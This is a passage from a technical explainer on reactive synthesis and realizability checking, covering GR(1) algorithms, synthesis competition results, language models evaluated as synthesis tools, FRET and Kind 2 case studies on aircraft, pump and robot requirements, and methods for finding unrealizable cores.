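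Many specifications are much easier than the worst case, and tools take advantage of this. *SemML 2.0* describes a tool that builds the automaton piece by piece and repeatedly checks whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game. If the controller can win without leaving that part, the tool can ignore the rest. Each state is labeled with the formulas that remain to be satisfied, and a machine-learning model uses these labels to predict which moves are worth exploring. A bad prediction slows the search but cannot change the verdict, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy. Kretinsky, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) presented the first version of the tool in *SemML*. That version won the 2024 realizability tracks of the field's annual competition, which had been dominated for years by another tool, Strix.

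Some formulas, called obligations, need only a simpler automaton. An obligation is a Boolean combination of requirements that something bad never happens and requirements that something good happens at least once. The arbiter with the one-step deadline is an example. In a suitable automaton for an obligation, the states on any one loop are either all accepting or all rejecting, so the tool can shrink the automaton almost as easily as one that reads finite words. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* counts at least 262 obligations among the 959 distinct LTL specifications in the competition's collection. It extends Spot, the software library that includes the synthesis tool ltlsynt, with a faster method for obligations.

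### Bounded synthesis

In bounded synthesis, the tool picks a number k and uses a solver to check whether any controller with k states meets the specification. If none does, it tries a larger k. This method avoids building a deterministic automaton.

To test a candidate controller, the tool uses a nondeterministic automaton for the negated specification, which recognizes the bad traces. The controller is correct if no run of this automaton on the controller's traces visits a marked state infinitely often. To show this, the solver must assign a number to each reachable pair of a controller state and an automaton state, so that the numbers rise at each marked state and never fall along a run. No such assignment exists if a loop contains a marked state, because the numbers would have to rise on every pass around the loop. The solver finds the controller and the numbers together, as unknowns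 in one large formula.

If a tool searched only for a controller, it would never finish on an unrealizable specification, so it also searches for an environment strategy of limited size. By Büchi and Landweber's theorem, one side has a winning strategy with finite memory, so one of the two searches eventually succeeds. The method works well when a small strategy exists, even if the deterministic automaton would be huge. In the worst case, the smallest strategy is doubly exponential in size.

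### The GR(1) fragment

GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1") restricts the form of the specification so that a tool can solve the game directly on the states, without translating a formula into an automaton. Assumptions and guarantees may each contain conditions on the first step, conditions relating each step to the next, and conditions of the form □◇p. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (Firman, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) says that this form covers most well-known LTL specification patterns.

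Some formulas, such as the guarantee □(r → ◇g), need rewriting first because they do not have the right form. An engineer or a tool can add a variable w that is true while a request is unanswered. Rules relating each step to the next keep w up to date, and the guarantee becomes □◇¬w.

GR(1) tools also commonly use a stricter link between assumptions and guarantees than A → G. The controller must obey its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment has obeyed its step-by-step assumptions. Under plain A → G, a controller could break a guarantee and still win by forcing the environment to break an assumption later.

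Let A₁, …, Aₙ be the sets of states in which the environment's "infinitely often" conditions are true, and G₁, …, Gₘ the corresponding sets for the controller, which are its goals. The winning region is:

W = νZ. ⋂ⱼ μY. ⋃ᵢ νX. (Gⱼ ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Aᵢ ∩ Pre(X))

The symbols ⋂ⱼ and ⋃ᵢ mean that the controller must be able to pursue every goal j, and that at any point it may rely on any one assumption i. The three nested fixed points do different jobs:

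- **Z, the outer level,** makes sure the game can go on after each goal. Reaching Gⱼ only counts if the controller can then stay in Z, where it can still reach all the other goals.
- **Y, the middle level,** measures progress. It starts empty and grows outward from the goal in layers. From each new layer the controller can force the game into an earlier one or wait for the environment, so it cannot put off the goal forever by its own choice.
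- **X, the inner level,** covers the waiting. It contains states where Aᵢ is false and the controller can hold its position until something changes. If nothing ever does, Aᵢ is false forever and the environment has broken its assumption.

The arbiter with one device, the goal □◇¬w and the assumption □◇a illustrates how the levels work. The arbiter again reads the inputs first. On the first pass, X keeps every state in which no request is waiting, because those states meet the goal. It also keeps the states in which a request is waiting on a locked bus, because the arbiter can wait there and give the grant when the bus unlocks. The remaining states are those in which a request is waiting on an unlocked bus. From these, the next step either allows a grant or locks the bus, so the game enters a state already in Y, and Y grows to include every state. No states are therefore removed from Z, and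 the specification is realizable.

Without the assumption, the part of the formula containing X drops out. Y then contains only the states with no waiting request, because the environment can keep the bus locked while a request is waiting. Those states fail on the next pass for Z, since the environment can make a request and lock the bus in the same step. The winning region is therefore empty, which agrees with the earlier argument about a bus that stays locked forever.

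With N states, each level needs at most N rounds, so a direct implementation takes time cubic in N. Storing and reusing intermediate results reduces this to quadratic. But N is 2 to the power of the number of variables, so the running time is still exponential in the size of the specification, compared with doubly exponential for full LTL. Tools usually represent a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests on the variables, and compute Pre for the whole set at once.

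Firman and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the number of rounds. One is to stop as soon as the controller loses from some initial input, without computing the rest of the winning region. In their example, a counter c can hold values from 0 to 10,000, the controller has to increase it by 1 at each step, and c must be odd infinitely often. No controller can do this, because the counter runs out of values. The standard algorithm removes the two largest remaining values in each round, so it needs about 5,000 rounds. If c starts at 10,000, stopping early reduces this to two rounds. If c starts at 0, stopping early doesn't help, because 0 is among the last values removed.

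In *Efficient Reactive Synthesis*, Ye and Ruess (2024) claim a much better bound, polynomial time in the length of the specification, for a fragment they say is more expressive than GR(1). The bound is doubtful because the fragment includes □p for any formula p without temporal operators. If all the variables are outputs, □p is realizable exactly when p is satisfiable, so their algorithm would solve the satisfiability problem in polynomial time, which would imply that P = NP.

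### How far the tools reach

The Reactive Synthesis Competition, SYNTCOMP, compares tools every year on a shared set of specifications. The 2025 set had 1,586 LTL specifications, and each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification. ltlsynt won with 1,297 solved, two more than SemML. The ranking is weak evidence about the methods because, according to *SemML 2.0*, new specifications in the 2025 set triggered a crash in SemML that was trivial to fix.

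The SemML team then ran the tools on 1,585 of the specifications, allowing 30 minutes for each. The last column shows the number of "realizable" or "unrealizable" verdicts, which did not require the tool to construct a controller.

| Tool | Solved in the 2025 competition | Decided in the SemML team's tests |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | did not exist yet | 1,412 |
| SemML, first version | 1,295 | 1,361 |
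| Strix | did not take part | 1,346 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | 1,319 |

All four tools solved 924 of the specifications in under 10 seconds, and none solved 128. The comparison therefore depends on the remaining 533, so a lead of a few dozen is substantial. The overall percentage solved is less informative for an engineer because it depends on how many easy and hard cases the organizers included. Many of the specifications are also the same design at different sizes, such as a detector that waits for signals from more clients in each larger version. On the largest version of each of 57 such designs, ltlsynt and SemML solved only 19.

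### Reasoning models as synthesis tools

In May 2026, a general-purpose language model overtook these tools. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) removed names and comments that might hint at the answer from the 1,586 specifications, then gave each one to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The language models wrote their solutions in Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker, a program that tests whether every possible execution of a design satisfies a formula, then checked each solution. If it found a violation, it returned the violating execution, called a counterexample, and the language model tried again.

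| Model | Solved at the first attempt | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 solved 170 more problems than ltlsynt had in the competition. It solved 55 more than SemML 2.0, which only had to decide realizability for a problem to count. The gap is wider on the 57 large designs, where GPT-5.5 solved an average of 41 at the first attempt, compared with 19 for the two older tools.

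A language model can be wrong about whether a specification is realizable, so in this setup it must supply a solution that a model checker can verify. To show that the specification is realizable, the language model writes a controller, and the model checker checks whether the controller meets the specification for every input sequence. To show that the specification is unrealizable, the language model writes an environment strategy, with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged, and the model checker checks whether the specification fails whatever the controller does. If the solution fails the check, the specification counts as unsolved. The verdict therefore depends on the model checker and the programs that translate the solution's Verilog code, not on the language model's reasoning. Checking a solution is also much easier than synthesizing one, since it needs only polynomial memory in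 the worst case.

The check on environment strategies may accept invalid ones because it does not enforce the order of moves. If the controller reads the inputs first, the environment must choose them before it sees the controller's outputs for the same step. A hardware module can react to those outputs within the step, which would give the environment an unfair advantage. For □(r ↔ g), a module that sets r to the opposite of g would always break the requirement, although a controller can meet it by copying r. The prompt published in the full paper, *Natural Synthesis* (2026), does not forbid such modules, and the published checking procedure does not test for them. Of GPT-5.5's 1,392 first-attempt solutions, 752 were environment strategies. The paper does not report how many of them react within the step, so its "unrealizable" verdicts are less secure than its "realizable" ones. A tool could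 prevent this by rejecting any environment module whose outputs depend on the controller's outputs from the same step.

Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) had reported a much less favorable result in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*. They tested GPT-5 on the 433 competition specifications marked as realizable. It solved 229 when it wrote controllers in the model checker's own input language, and 150 when it had to describe circuits gate by gate. ltlsynt produced controllers for 396, taking an average of 4.6 seconds for each, while GPT-5 averaged 107 seconds on the specifications it solved. *Natural Synthesis* lists the GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, which greatly understates its success rate because the other 1,153 specifications were not part of the test.

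Schmitt and colleagues attribute the difference to four changes: they included unrealizable specifications, asked for Verilog, returned counterexamples and allowed more reasoning. Egolf and colleagues had queried GPT-5 once per specification, at a medium reasoning setting, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) and 10 minutes for both writing and checking. Of the 204 failures in the better format, 72 ran out of tokens, 51 had syntax errors, 41 ran out of time during checking, and only 40 were controllers that the model checker had shown to be wrong.

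Counterexamples explain little of the gap, because GPT-5.5 solved 88% of its specifications before it received any. More reasoning does help, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off. But at the medium setting, which Egolf and colleagues also used, it already solved 1,287 (81%) at the first attempt, using about 3,450 reasoning tokens on average. The newer model probably accounts for much of the improvement, although the four reasons don't include the change of model.

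## How are numerical requirements checked, and what has this found in practice?

The games described so far have finitely many states because every variable is either true or false. Requirements for vehicles and medical devices also involve speeds, doses and timers. If a variable can hold any whole number or any real number, the game has infinitely many states, and a tool that removes losing states round by round may never finish. Checking realizability is then undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine for every specification whether it is realizable. Existing tools can check many specifications, but on the others they run out of time or return "unknown".

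These tools use SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula mixing logic and arithmetic can be true. A single formula such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 can describe infinitely many states, so the tools don't need to list them. The tools in this section only handle requirements that a finite trace can violate, such as "the alarm sounds within 5 steps". They can't handle "the alarm eventually sounds", because the alarm could still sound after any finite trace ends.

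### Viable states

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a class exercise that showed the need for such a check. The researchers, at the aerospace company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, were developing a way to use the requirements on a system's components to prove the system safe before the components are built. Such a proof means nothing if one of the components is impossible to build. Six teams of graduate students tried the method on the software for a microwave oven. Every team proved the oven safe, but only one had written component requirements that a programmer could implement.

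One team required an oven's remaining cooking time to fall at every step while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same whenever the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button. These requirements conflict if the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody is pressing a button. The tool's earlier satisfiability check had not found a problem, because the two situations need not occur together.

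The definition of realizability for numerical specifications starts from a single state. Let s be the current values of the outputs and internal variables, i the next inputs, and s′ the values that the controller chooses in response. A(s, i) means that the assumptions allow i after s, and G(s, i, s′) means that the guarantees allow the response. Then:

Viable(s) = ∀i (A(s, i) → ∃s′ (G(s, i, s′) ∧ Viable(s′)))

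A state is viable if, for every allowed input, there is a response that meets the guarantees and leads to a viable state. This definition is recursive, so the viable states are the largest set that satisfies it, which is the winning region from the previous section. A specification is realizable if some allowed initial state is viable. The controller reads each input before it responds, as in the Mealy convention.

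For example, suppose a tank starts empty and must always hold between 0 and 10 liters. At each step, the environment pours in up to 3 liters and the controller drains up to 2. From any level above 9, the environment can overfill the tank by pouring in 3 liters, even if the controller drains 2, so round 1 leaves only the levels from 0 to 9. Round 2 leaves 0 to 8, because from any higher level the environment can force the tank above 9. After ten rounds only level 0 remains, and round 11 removes it too, so the specification is unrealizable. If the environment can pour in at most 2 liters, every level from 0 to 10 is viable.

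The rounds end here even though there are infinitely many levels, but this is not always so. In an example from Gacek and colleagues, a counter may start at any whole number from 0 up and must drop by 1 at each step without going below 0. Every starting value eventually fails, so no state is viable. But a counter that starts at 1,000 lasts 1,000 steps, and larger values last longer, so each round leaves infinitely many values to examine.

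### The k-induction check

The team built its first check into JKind, which Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *The JKind Model Checker*, describe as an open-source tool for proving or refuting properties of systems with infinitely many states. The check adapts k-induction, a standard method for proving that a property always holds. It tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with two tests for each n:

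- **Base check:** take any trace of n steps that starts in an allowed initial state and has obeyed the assumptions and guarantees so far. Whatever allowed input comes next, the controller has a legal response.
- **Extend check:** the same is true of traces of n steps that start in any state at all.

The specification is realizable if the base check passes at every length up to n and the extend check passes at n. For the tank with an inflow of at most 2 liters, this happens at n = 1. Any legal step ends with a level between 0 and 10, and from there the controller can always make another legal step. The companion paper *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) uses a proof assistant to confirm that "realizable" answers are correct.

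If the base check fails, the tool reports "unrealizable", but this answer can be wrong. The check is a simplified test that covers every legal trace, including those in which the controller has made a bad choice that leaves it no legal next step. For example, it would reject the realizable specification □(u → ○w) ∧ □(v → ○¬w), with u and v as outputs, because a controller could set both to true, and w would then have to be both true and false at the next step. An exact test would determine whether a controller that chooses well can keep satisfying the specification for n steps. Its formula alternates between "for every input" and "there is a response" n times, which is too hard for current solvers even when n is small.

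In 2015 the team thought false alarms of this kind were unlikely in practice. The tool had reached an answer for 18 of 20 component specifications, each in under two seconds, and the team had confirmed every "unrealizable" answer by hand.

A puzzle later exposed the weakness of the k-induction check. Cinderella has five buckets in a circle, each holding up to 2 liters. In every round her stepmother pours 1 liter into the buckets, divided as she likes, and Cinderella can then empty two neighboring buckets. Cinderella can always prevent an overflow, but the check returned "unrealizable". *Validity-Guided Synthesis of Reactive Systems from Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2017) prints the trace that the tool produced as evidence. Before the last round, bucket 1 holds 1.36 liters and bucket 3 holds 1.83. The stepmother then pours in enough to bring both to 2.03.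 The two buckets are not neighbors, so Cinderella can empty only one. She had not emptied bucket 3 in the previous three rounds, and with the same pours, emptying it one round earlier would have prevented the overflow.

### The fixed-point check

Katis and colleagues' alternative computes the viable states directly, in rounds like those for finite games. It starts with F as the set of all states and uses the solver to check whether, for every state in F and every allowed input, some response meets the guarantees and stays in F. If not, the solver returns a formula describing the pairs of state and input that do have such a response. The tool removes from F every state with an allowed input the formula doesn't cover, then repeats the check.

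The tool removes a state if even one allowed input leaves the system with no acceptable response. Keeping only the combinations in the formula would be simpler, but it would also forbid some inputs that the environment is free to send. When the loop stops, F contains exactly the viable states, so both "realizable" and "unrealizable" answers are reliable. With infinitely many states, the loop may never stop, as would happen for the counter that starts at any number.

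The new check proved the Cinderella specification realizable in 4.7 seconds. Katis and colleagues compared the two checks on 124 specifications, 59 of them from industrial and classroom projects. The fixed-point check solved all 124 in an average of 2.78 seconds, while the k-induction check solved 113 and averaged 5.72 seconds.

The k-induction check is usually faster on larger aerospace specifications. In *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Mavridou, Katis and colleagues ran both checks on specifications from three industrial-scale projects. In several cases the k-induction check answered within two seconds while the fixed-point check was still running after 12 hours. But the k-induction check also gave a false alarm on a realistic specification, a set of six requirements for a monitor that compares three redundant signals. It reported that the specification was unrealizable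 after 3.33 seconds, and the fixed-point check proved it realizable after 242.67 seconds. The researchers suggest using the k-induction check for quick "realizable" answers and the fixed-point check to establish that a specification is unrealizable.

Larraz and Tinelli added a realizability check to Kind 2, another open-source model checker, developed at the University of Iowa (*Realizability Checking of Contracts with Kind 2*, 2022). The check largely follows the fixed-point method (Larraz, Viswanathan and colleagues, *Beyond model checking of idealized Lustre in Kind 2*, 2022). JKind's version needed a specialized solver, while Kind 2 uses quantifier elimination, which general SMT solvers provide. Quantifier elimination rewrites a formula containing "there is" or "for every" as an equivalent formula without those phrases. For the tank, it would turn "there is a d between 0 and 2 with x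 + 3 − d ≤ 10" into "x ≤ 9".

For an unrealizable specification, Kind 2 prints a legal trace that leads to a dead end, along with a set of guarantees that conflict there. A full counterstrategy would explain more but can be too large to read. According to the manual page *Contract Check*, Kind 2 also checks by default whether the environment's side of the specification is realizable. This catches assumptions that no environment can satisfy, which the main check cannot detect.

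### FRET and its restricted English

JKind and Kind 2 read Lustre, a programming language for embedded controllers. Few people who write requirements know Lustre. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which is free and open source, lets them write in a restricted English called FRETish and translates the result into temporal logic and Lustre. Each FRETish sentence has up to six fields. The example in the table is a lung ventilator requirement from *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025).

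| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the mode in which the requirement applies | in StartUpMode mode |
| Condition | what triggers it | when initDone |
| Component | the part of the system responsible | Controller |
| "shall" | marks the sentence as a requirement | shall |
| Timing | when the response must happen | at the next timepoint |
| Response | what must be true | satisfy SelfTestMode |

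Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. Conditions and responses can contain arithmetic, as in the requirement that a rover's battery charge always stay above 0.

The fields make engineers settle questions that ordinary English leaves open. *Let's speak FRETish*, a talk by Mavridou about the tool, gives the example of a requirement that an autopilot "shall change states" when the pilot is in control. This wording does not specify whether the rule applies at every moment the pilot is in control or only when the pilot takes over, or how quickly the change must happen. In FRETish, "when" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" covers every step at which it is true. If an engineer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", which JKind's checks cannot handle unless something else sets a deadline.

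Farrell and colleagues used FRET in four projects: an aircraft engine controller (42 requirements), the lung ventilator (121), an inspection rover (28) and a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages (20). The engine controller project began with 14 requirements in ordinary English from Collins Aerospace. The other 28 came from discussions with the company's engineers and from the system's test cases.

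Many projects use FRET only to write requirements and pass them to other tools. Two of the five example projects Mavridou lists used the realizability check: a NASA aircraft design and a demonstration safety system for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Splitting a specification into parts

A large set of requirements often consists of smaller sets that can be checked separately. To find them, FRET builds a graph with one point for each requirement and a line between any two that mention the same output or internal variable. Requirements connected directly or through others form one part. Mavridou and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the assumptions, the whole specification is realizable exactly when every part is.

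Parts may share inputs because each part's controller has to handle every allowed input sequence anyway. No two parts set the same output, so their controllers can run in parallel. If two parts did share an output, each might be realizable alone but require a different value for it.

The condition is that the assumptions restrict only the inputs, whatever the state of the controller, and that every part keeps all of them. If one part kept only the assumption i > 0 and another only i < 3, an input of 5 would break an assumption of the whole specification, which would then require nothing, but the first part would still require a response. The tool could then report a conflict that does not exist. Assumptions that involve outputs can also make the parts differ from the whole. For example, if the environment is assumed to send no requests while a "busy" light is on, a controller can leave the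 light on to meet a requirement that it otherwise could not. A controller for a part without the light cannot do this. When parts share no outputs but keep different assumptions, the whole specification is realizable if every part is, but it may also be realizable when some part is not.

A liquid mixer with 12 requirements shows how the method works. Its controller opens and closes three valves, runs a stirring motor and starts two timers. Each requirement mentions at most one of these outputs.

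| Output | Requirements | Realizable |
|---|---|---|
| Valve 0 | 1, 2 and 9 | no |
| Valve 1 | 3, 4 and 10 | yes |
| Valve 2 | 8 and 11 | yes |
| Stirring motor | 6 and 12 | yes |
| 60-second timer | 5 | yes |
| 120-second timer | 7 | yes |

Under requirement 1, valve 0 opens when someone presses the start button, provided that the liquid has not reached level 1. Under requirement 9, valve 0 closes when someone presses the emergency button. If someone presses both buttons at once while the liquid is below level 1, the valve must be both open and closed. The other valves and the motor also have emergency rules, but the requirements that switch them on avoid this conflict because they apply only "until" someone presses the emergency button, an exception that requirement 1 lacks.

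### Aircraft specifications

The aerospace company Lockheed Martin published a set of challenge problems to test formal methods on requirements typical of flight-critical systems. One is a simplified state machine for an advanced autopilot, with 13 requirements. Under one requirement, the autopilot moves from TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. Under another, it moves from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Both conditions can hold at once, and the autopilot would then have to enter two states at the same time.

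The fixed-point check took 1,524.82 seconds to find the whole specification unrealizable. When FRET split it into three parts, two of which were unrealizable, the total time fell to 6.74 seconds. The developers later replaced JKind's specialized solver with quantifier elimination in the SMT solver Z3, and the analysis took 0.6 seconds. This suggests that the solver caused much of the original delay, and that the benefit of splitting depends on the solver.

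The table shows the fixed-point check's results on some of the specifications, with times in seconds.

| Specification | Requirements | Parts | Whole specification | Part by part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid mixer | 12 | 6 | 10.27 | 5.85 | unrealizable |
| Autopilot state machine | 13 | 3 | 1,524.82 | 6.74 | unrealizable |
| Control loop regulators | 10 | 5 | 99.52 | 5.72 | realizable |
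| Flight control computer | 9 | 7 | over 12 hours | 6.38 for six parts, over 12 hours for the other | unknown |
| The same, with long requirements split | 79 | 38 | over 12 hours | 16.41 | realizable |
| Output selection | 10 | 2 | over 12 hours | 1.12 for one part, over 12 hours for the other | unrealizable |
| The same, with long requirements split | 190 | 21 | over 12 hours | 640.89 | unrealizable |

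The last four rows come from a flight control system for a NASA aircraft simulation, in which four computers check one another. The specification originally had long requirements that applied one rule to many variables, such as keeping each of a list of actuator commands between 0 and 50, and so tied together unrelated outputs. The researchers gave every variable its own requirement, which increased the number of requirements for the flight control computer from 9 to 79. The solver then handled about 30 variables at a time instead of 1,481, and the fixed-point check could settle the whole specification.

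The output selection component, which decides how strongly each computer's commands act on the aircraft, had two faults. Gacek and colleagues found the first with the k-induction check. If the data link between computers has failed, the component must set a gain to 1. If the link reports that the component has failed, it must set the same gain to 0. A failed link that sends such a report triggers both rules. The engineers who drafted the requirements and those who formalized them had all missed this conflict. The researchers concluded that the specification lacked an assumption that a failed link never sends such a report. Adding the assumption would remove the conflict from the specification, but whether it is true depends on the hardware.

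Splitting the specification revealed the second fault. One of its two parts was a single "guarantee" that mentioned only inputs, so no controller could enforce it. The fixed-point check found this part unrealizable in 1.12 seconds, which showed that the whole specification was unrealizable even though the check on the other part timed out.

### An infusion pump

The k-induction check also found a fault in the requirements for a patient-controlled pump that delivers painkillers. Gacek and colleagues checked six components of its controller. Five were realizable, but the infusion manager, which sets the flow rate, was not. They traced the problem to two of its 12 requirements. The first sets the flow to zero in modes 0 and 1. The second, as written in English, limits the flow during a serious alarm to at most the "keep vein open" rate, a trickle that stops the vein from closing. The formal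 version instead set the flow equal to that rate, which may be above zero, so the two formal requirements can conflict when a serious alarm occurs in mode 0 or 1.

This explanation was incomplete. The mode is an output, so a controller can satisfy both requirements by never entering mode 0 or 1. FRET's developers later rewrote the specification in FRETish and found eight minimal unrealizable cores, which are sets of requirements that no controller can meet but that become realizable if any one requirement is removed. At least one core contains the zero-flow rule for mode 1, the alarm rule and a third requirement that forces the pump into mode 1 for certain inputs. Gacek and colleagues had identified the first two of these requirements, but their account omitted the third and the other cores.

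FRETish has a field for modes, so the developers replaced the numbered mode with a separate true-or-false variable for each mode, which turned 12 requirements into 26. Splitting this specification did not help because the mode variables linked all the requirements into a single part. The fixed-point check still took only 10.76 seconds.

### Specifications without an answer

SMT solvers work best on linear arithmetic, in which a formula may multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. Aircraft models often need nonlinear arithmetic. One of the Lockheed Martin problems has five requirements for a program that works out the best combination of control surfaces. Both checks returned "unknown" because its formulas are nonlinear, and splitting it into two parts made no difference. Both checks also failed to reach a result on four requirements for a predictor based on a neural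 network.

Splitting a set of requirements can at least narrow down which ones are hard to check. For a simulated Beaver airplane with an autopilot, the k-induction check returned "unknown" and the fixed-point check ran for 12 hours without a result. FRET divided the 13 requirements into three parts. The fixed-point check proved two parts realizable in a total of 8.68 seconds but timed out on the third, which contained the nonlinear formulas. An engineer would then know which requirements still need testing or review by hand.

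### A robot that helps people dress

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) applied FRET and Kind 2 to a robot that helps people dress. They started with 146 requirements from a hazard analysis. Some contained several obligations and others repeated one another, and the formal version had 117 distinct requirements. The numbers often came from an expert's experience in the laboratory. For example, a requirement to correct a problem in a "timely manner" became a requirement to correct it "within 30 seconds".

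The researchers divided the requirements into six categories, such as safety and communication, and checked each category separately. In the safety category, which had 42 requirements, Kind 2 crashed on one part, ran out of time on two and found four unrealizable, all of which failed at the first step. Similar failures appeared in three other categories, and the researchers attribute them to missing assumptions about the state in which the robot starts. The other two categories, with ten requirements in total, had no problems. This procedure could have missed conflicts between requirements in different categories.

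The check found one conflict within the communication category. The robot must confirm a command immediately whenever the command is ambiguous or a risk is present. But whenever a spoken command is incomplete or background noise drowns it out, the robot must use other channels as well as speech before confirming. These rules conflict when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, because the robot must confirm it immediately but also use other channels first.

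The robot only has to meet the requirements about incomplete and inaudible speech with a probability above 0.9. FRET can express this, but its realizability check treats such requirements as if they must always hold. The check can therefore report a conflict that would disappear if the robot could occasionally violate a requirement.

The researchers proposed changing the first requirement so that, when a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot uses several channels before it confirms. They repeated the check but did not report the result. The new wording removes the conflict with the other two requirements, but it no longer requires the robot to confirm anything, so a robot that never confirms a command would satisfy all three.

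## How is the cause of unrealizability located and explained?

A verdict of "unrealizable" is hard to act on by itself, because there is no program that an engineer can run and watch fail. Tools help by narrowing the specification down to a few guarantees that no controller can meet together, and by showing how the environment can force any controller to violate the specification.

### Unrealizable cores

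An unrealizable core is a minimal set of guarantees that no controller can meet. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give two cores for the bus arbiter without assumptions. Each contains the lock rule and the guarantee to answer one device, device 1 in the first core and device 2 in the second. The rule against simultaneous grants is in neither core, so an engineer looking for the fault can ignore it.

Tools can search for cores efficiently because adding guarantees never makes an unrealizable specification realizable. The proof takes two lines:

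- If H is a subset of G, a controller that meets every guarantee in G also meets every guarantee in H.
- So if no controller can meet H, no controller can meet G.

Starting from an unrealizable set of guarantees, a tool can find a core in a single pass, with one realizability check per guarantee. It leaves out each guarantee in turn and checks whether the remaining ones are realizable. If they are still unrealizable, the tool discards the guarantee for good. If they are realizable, every smaller set without that guarantee is realizable too, so every core inside the set must contain it. The tool therefore keeps it and never tests it again. Removing any guarantee from the resulting core would make it realizable, but the specification may contain a smaller core elsewhere.

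Unlike dropping a guarantee, dropping an assumption can make a realizable specification unrealizable. Tools usually keep all the assumptions while they minimize the guarantees. Otherwise the explanation could show the environment doing something the engineer had explicitly ruled out.

### Delta debugging on a lift

Testing guarantees one at a time is slow when a specification has hundreds of them and only a few are to blame. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt devised to find the part of an input that makes a program fail, tries to discard large blocks at once:

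1. Split the guarantees into two parts and check each part. If one is unrealizable by itself, discard everything else and start again with that part.
2. Otherwise, leave out each part in turn and check the rest. If the rest is unrealizable, discard the part and continue.
3. If neither step discards anything, split the guarantees into twice as many parts. Stop when every part is a single guarantee and the tool cannot leave out any of them.

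Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, use a lift with three floors as their example. The inputs b₁, b₂ and b₃ are true while there is a request at that floor, and the output f is the lift's current floor. The assumptions are that there are no requests at the start, that a request stays active until the lift reaches its floor, and that it disappears one step later. There are nine guarantees:

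| Name | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Start | The lift starts at floor 1. |
| Adjacent | The lift moves at most one floor per step. |
| Wait | The lift does not move up unless there is a request. |
| Answer 1, 2 and 3 | □◇(bᵢ → f = i): the lift eventually answers each request at floor i. |
| Visit 1, 2 and 3 | □◇(f = i): the lift visits floor i infinitely often. |

The table below traces delta debugging on this specification, splitting the guarantees in the order listed.

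| Guarantees left | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (Start, Adjacent, Wait, Answer 1), (Answer 2, Answer 3, Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3) | Both parts are realizable, so split further. |
| 9 | (Start, Adjacent), (Wait, Answer 1), (Answer 2, Answer 3), (Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3) | The rest is unrealizable without Start and Adjacent. Discard them. |
| 7 | (Wait, Answer 1), (Answer 2, Answer 3), (Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3) | Discard Answer 2 and Answer 3. |
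| 5 | (Wait, Answer 1), (Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3) | Both parts are realizable, so split further. |
| 5 | (Wait), (Answer 1), (Visit 1), (Visit 2, Visit 3) | Discard Answer 1. |
| 4 | (Wait), (Visit 1), (Visit 2, Visit 3) | Discard Visit 1. |
| 3 | (Wait), (Visit 2, Visit 3) | Both parts are realizable, so split further. |
| 3 | (Wait), (Visit 2), (Visit 3) | Any two are realizable together. Stop. |

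The core is Wait, Visit 2 and Visit 3. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can go down from floor 3 to floor 2 but never back up.

The tool can skip many checks, because every subset of a realizable set is realizable. With this shortcut the run takes nine checks, as many as testing the guarantees one at a time. The number of checks can be quadratic in the number of guarantees in the worst case and logarithmic in the best. On large specifications, delta debugging is usually faster than removing guarantees one at a time. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem (2013), in *Debugging Formal Specifications*, measured a total speed-up of 157 times on variants of a bus arbiter and a data buffer, although delta debugging was slower on a few of them.

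### QuickCore and Punch

Delta debugging treats all guarantees alike. Maoz and Shalom's algorithm QuickCore takes advantage of the three kinds of condition in GR(1), and begins with the kind that makes realizability checks slow:

1. It checks the specification without any "infinitely often" guarantees. If the rest is still unrealizable, the environment can win in finitely many steps, so QuickCore discards all the "infinitely often" conditions, including the assumptions. Otherwise, it keeps the other guarantees and uses delta debugging to minimize the "infinitely often" ones.
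2. It uses delta debugging to minimize the guarantees that relate each step to the next.
3. It computes the winning region once, then leaves out each initial guarantee in turn and checks whether the controller could start inside that region. Initial guarantees do not affect the region itself, so there is no need to recompute it.

For the lift, step 1 keeps Visit 2, step 2 keeps Wait and step 3 keeps Start. This core differs from the one in the table above but is equally correct. The lift starts at floor 1 and stays there if nobody presses a button.

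A second algorithm, Punch, finds all the cores. It starts from any one core and, for each member of that core, checks the whole specification without that member. If the rest is realizable, the member belongs to every core. If the rest is unrealizable, it contains another core, and Punch searches it in the same way. Punch cannot miss a core. No core contains another, so every other core lacks some member of the starting core and lies in one of the sets that Punch searches.

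The lift has six cores:

| Core | How the environment wins |
|---|---|
| Start, Wait, Visit 2 | Nobody presses a button, so the lift never leaves floor 1. |
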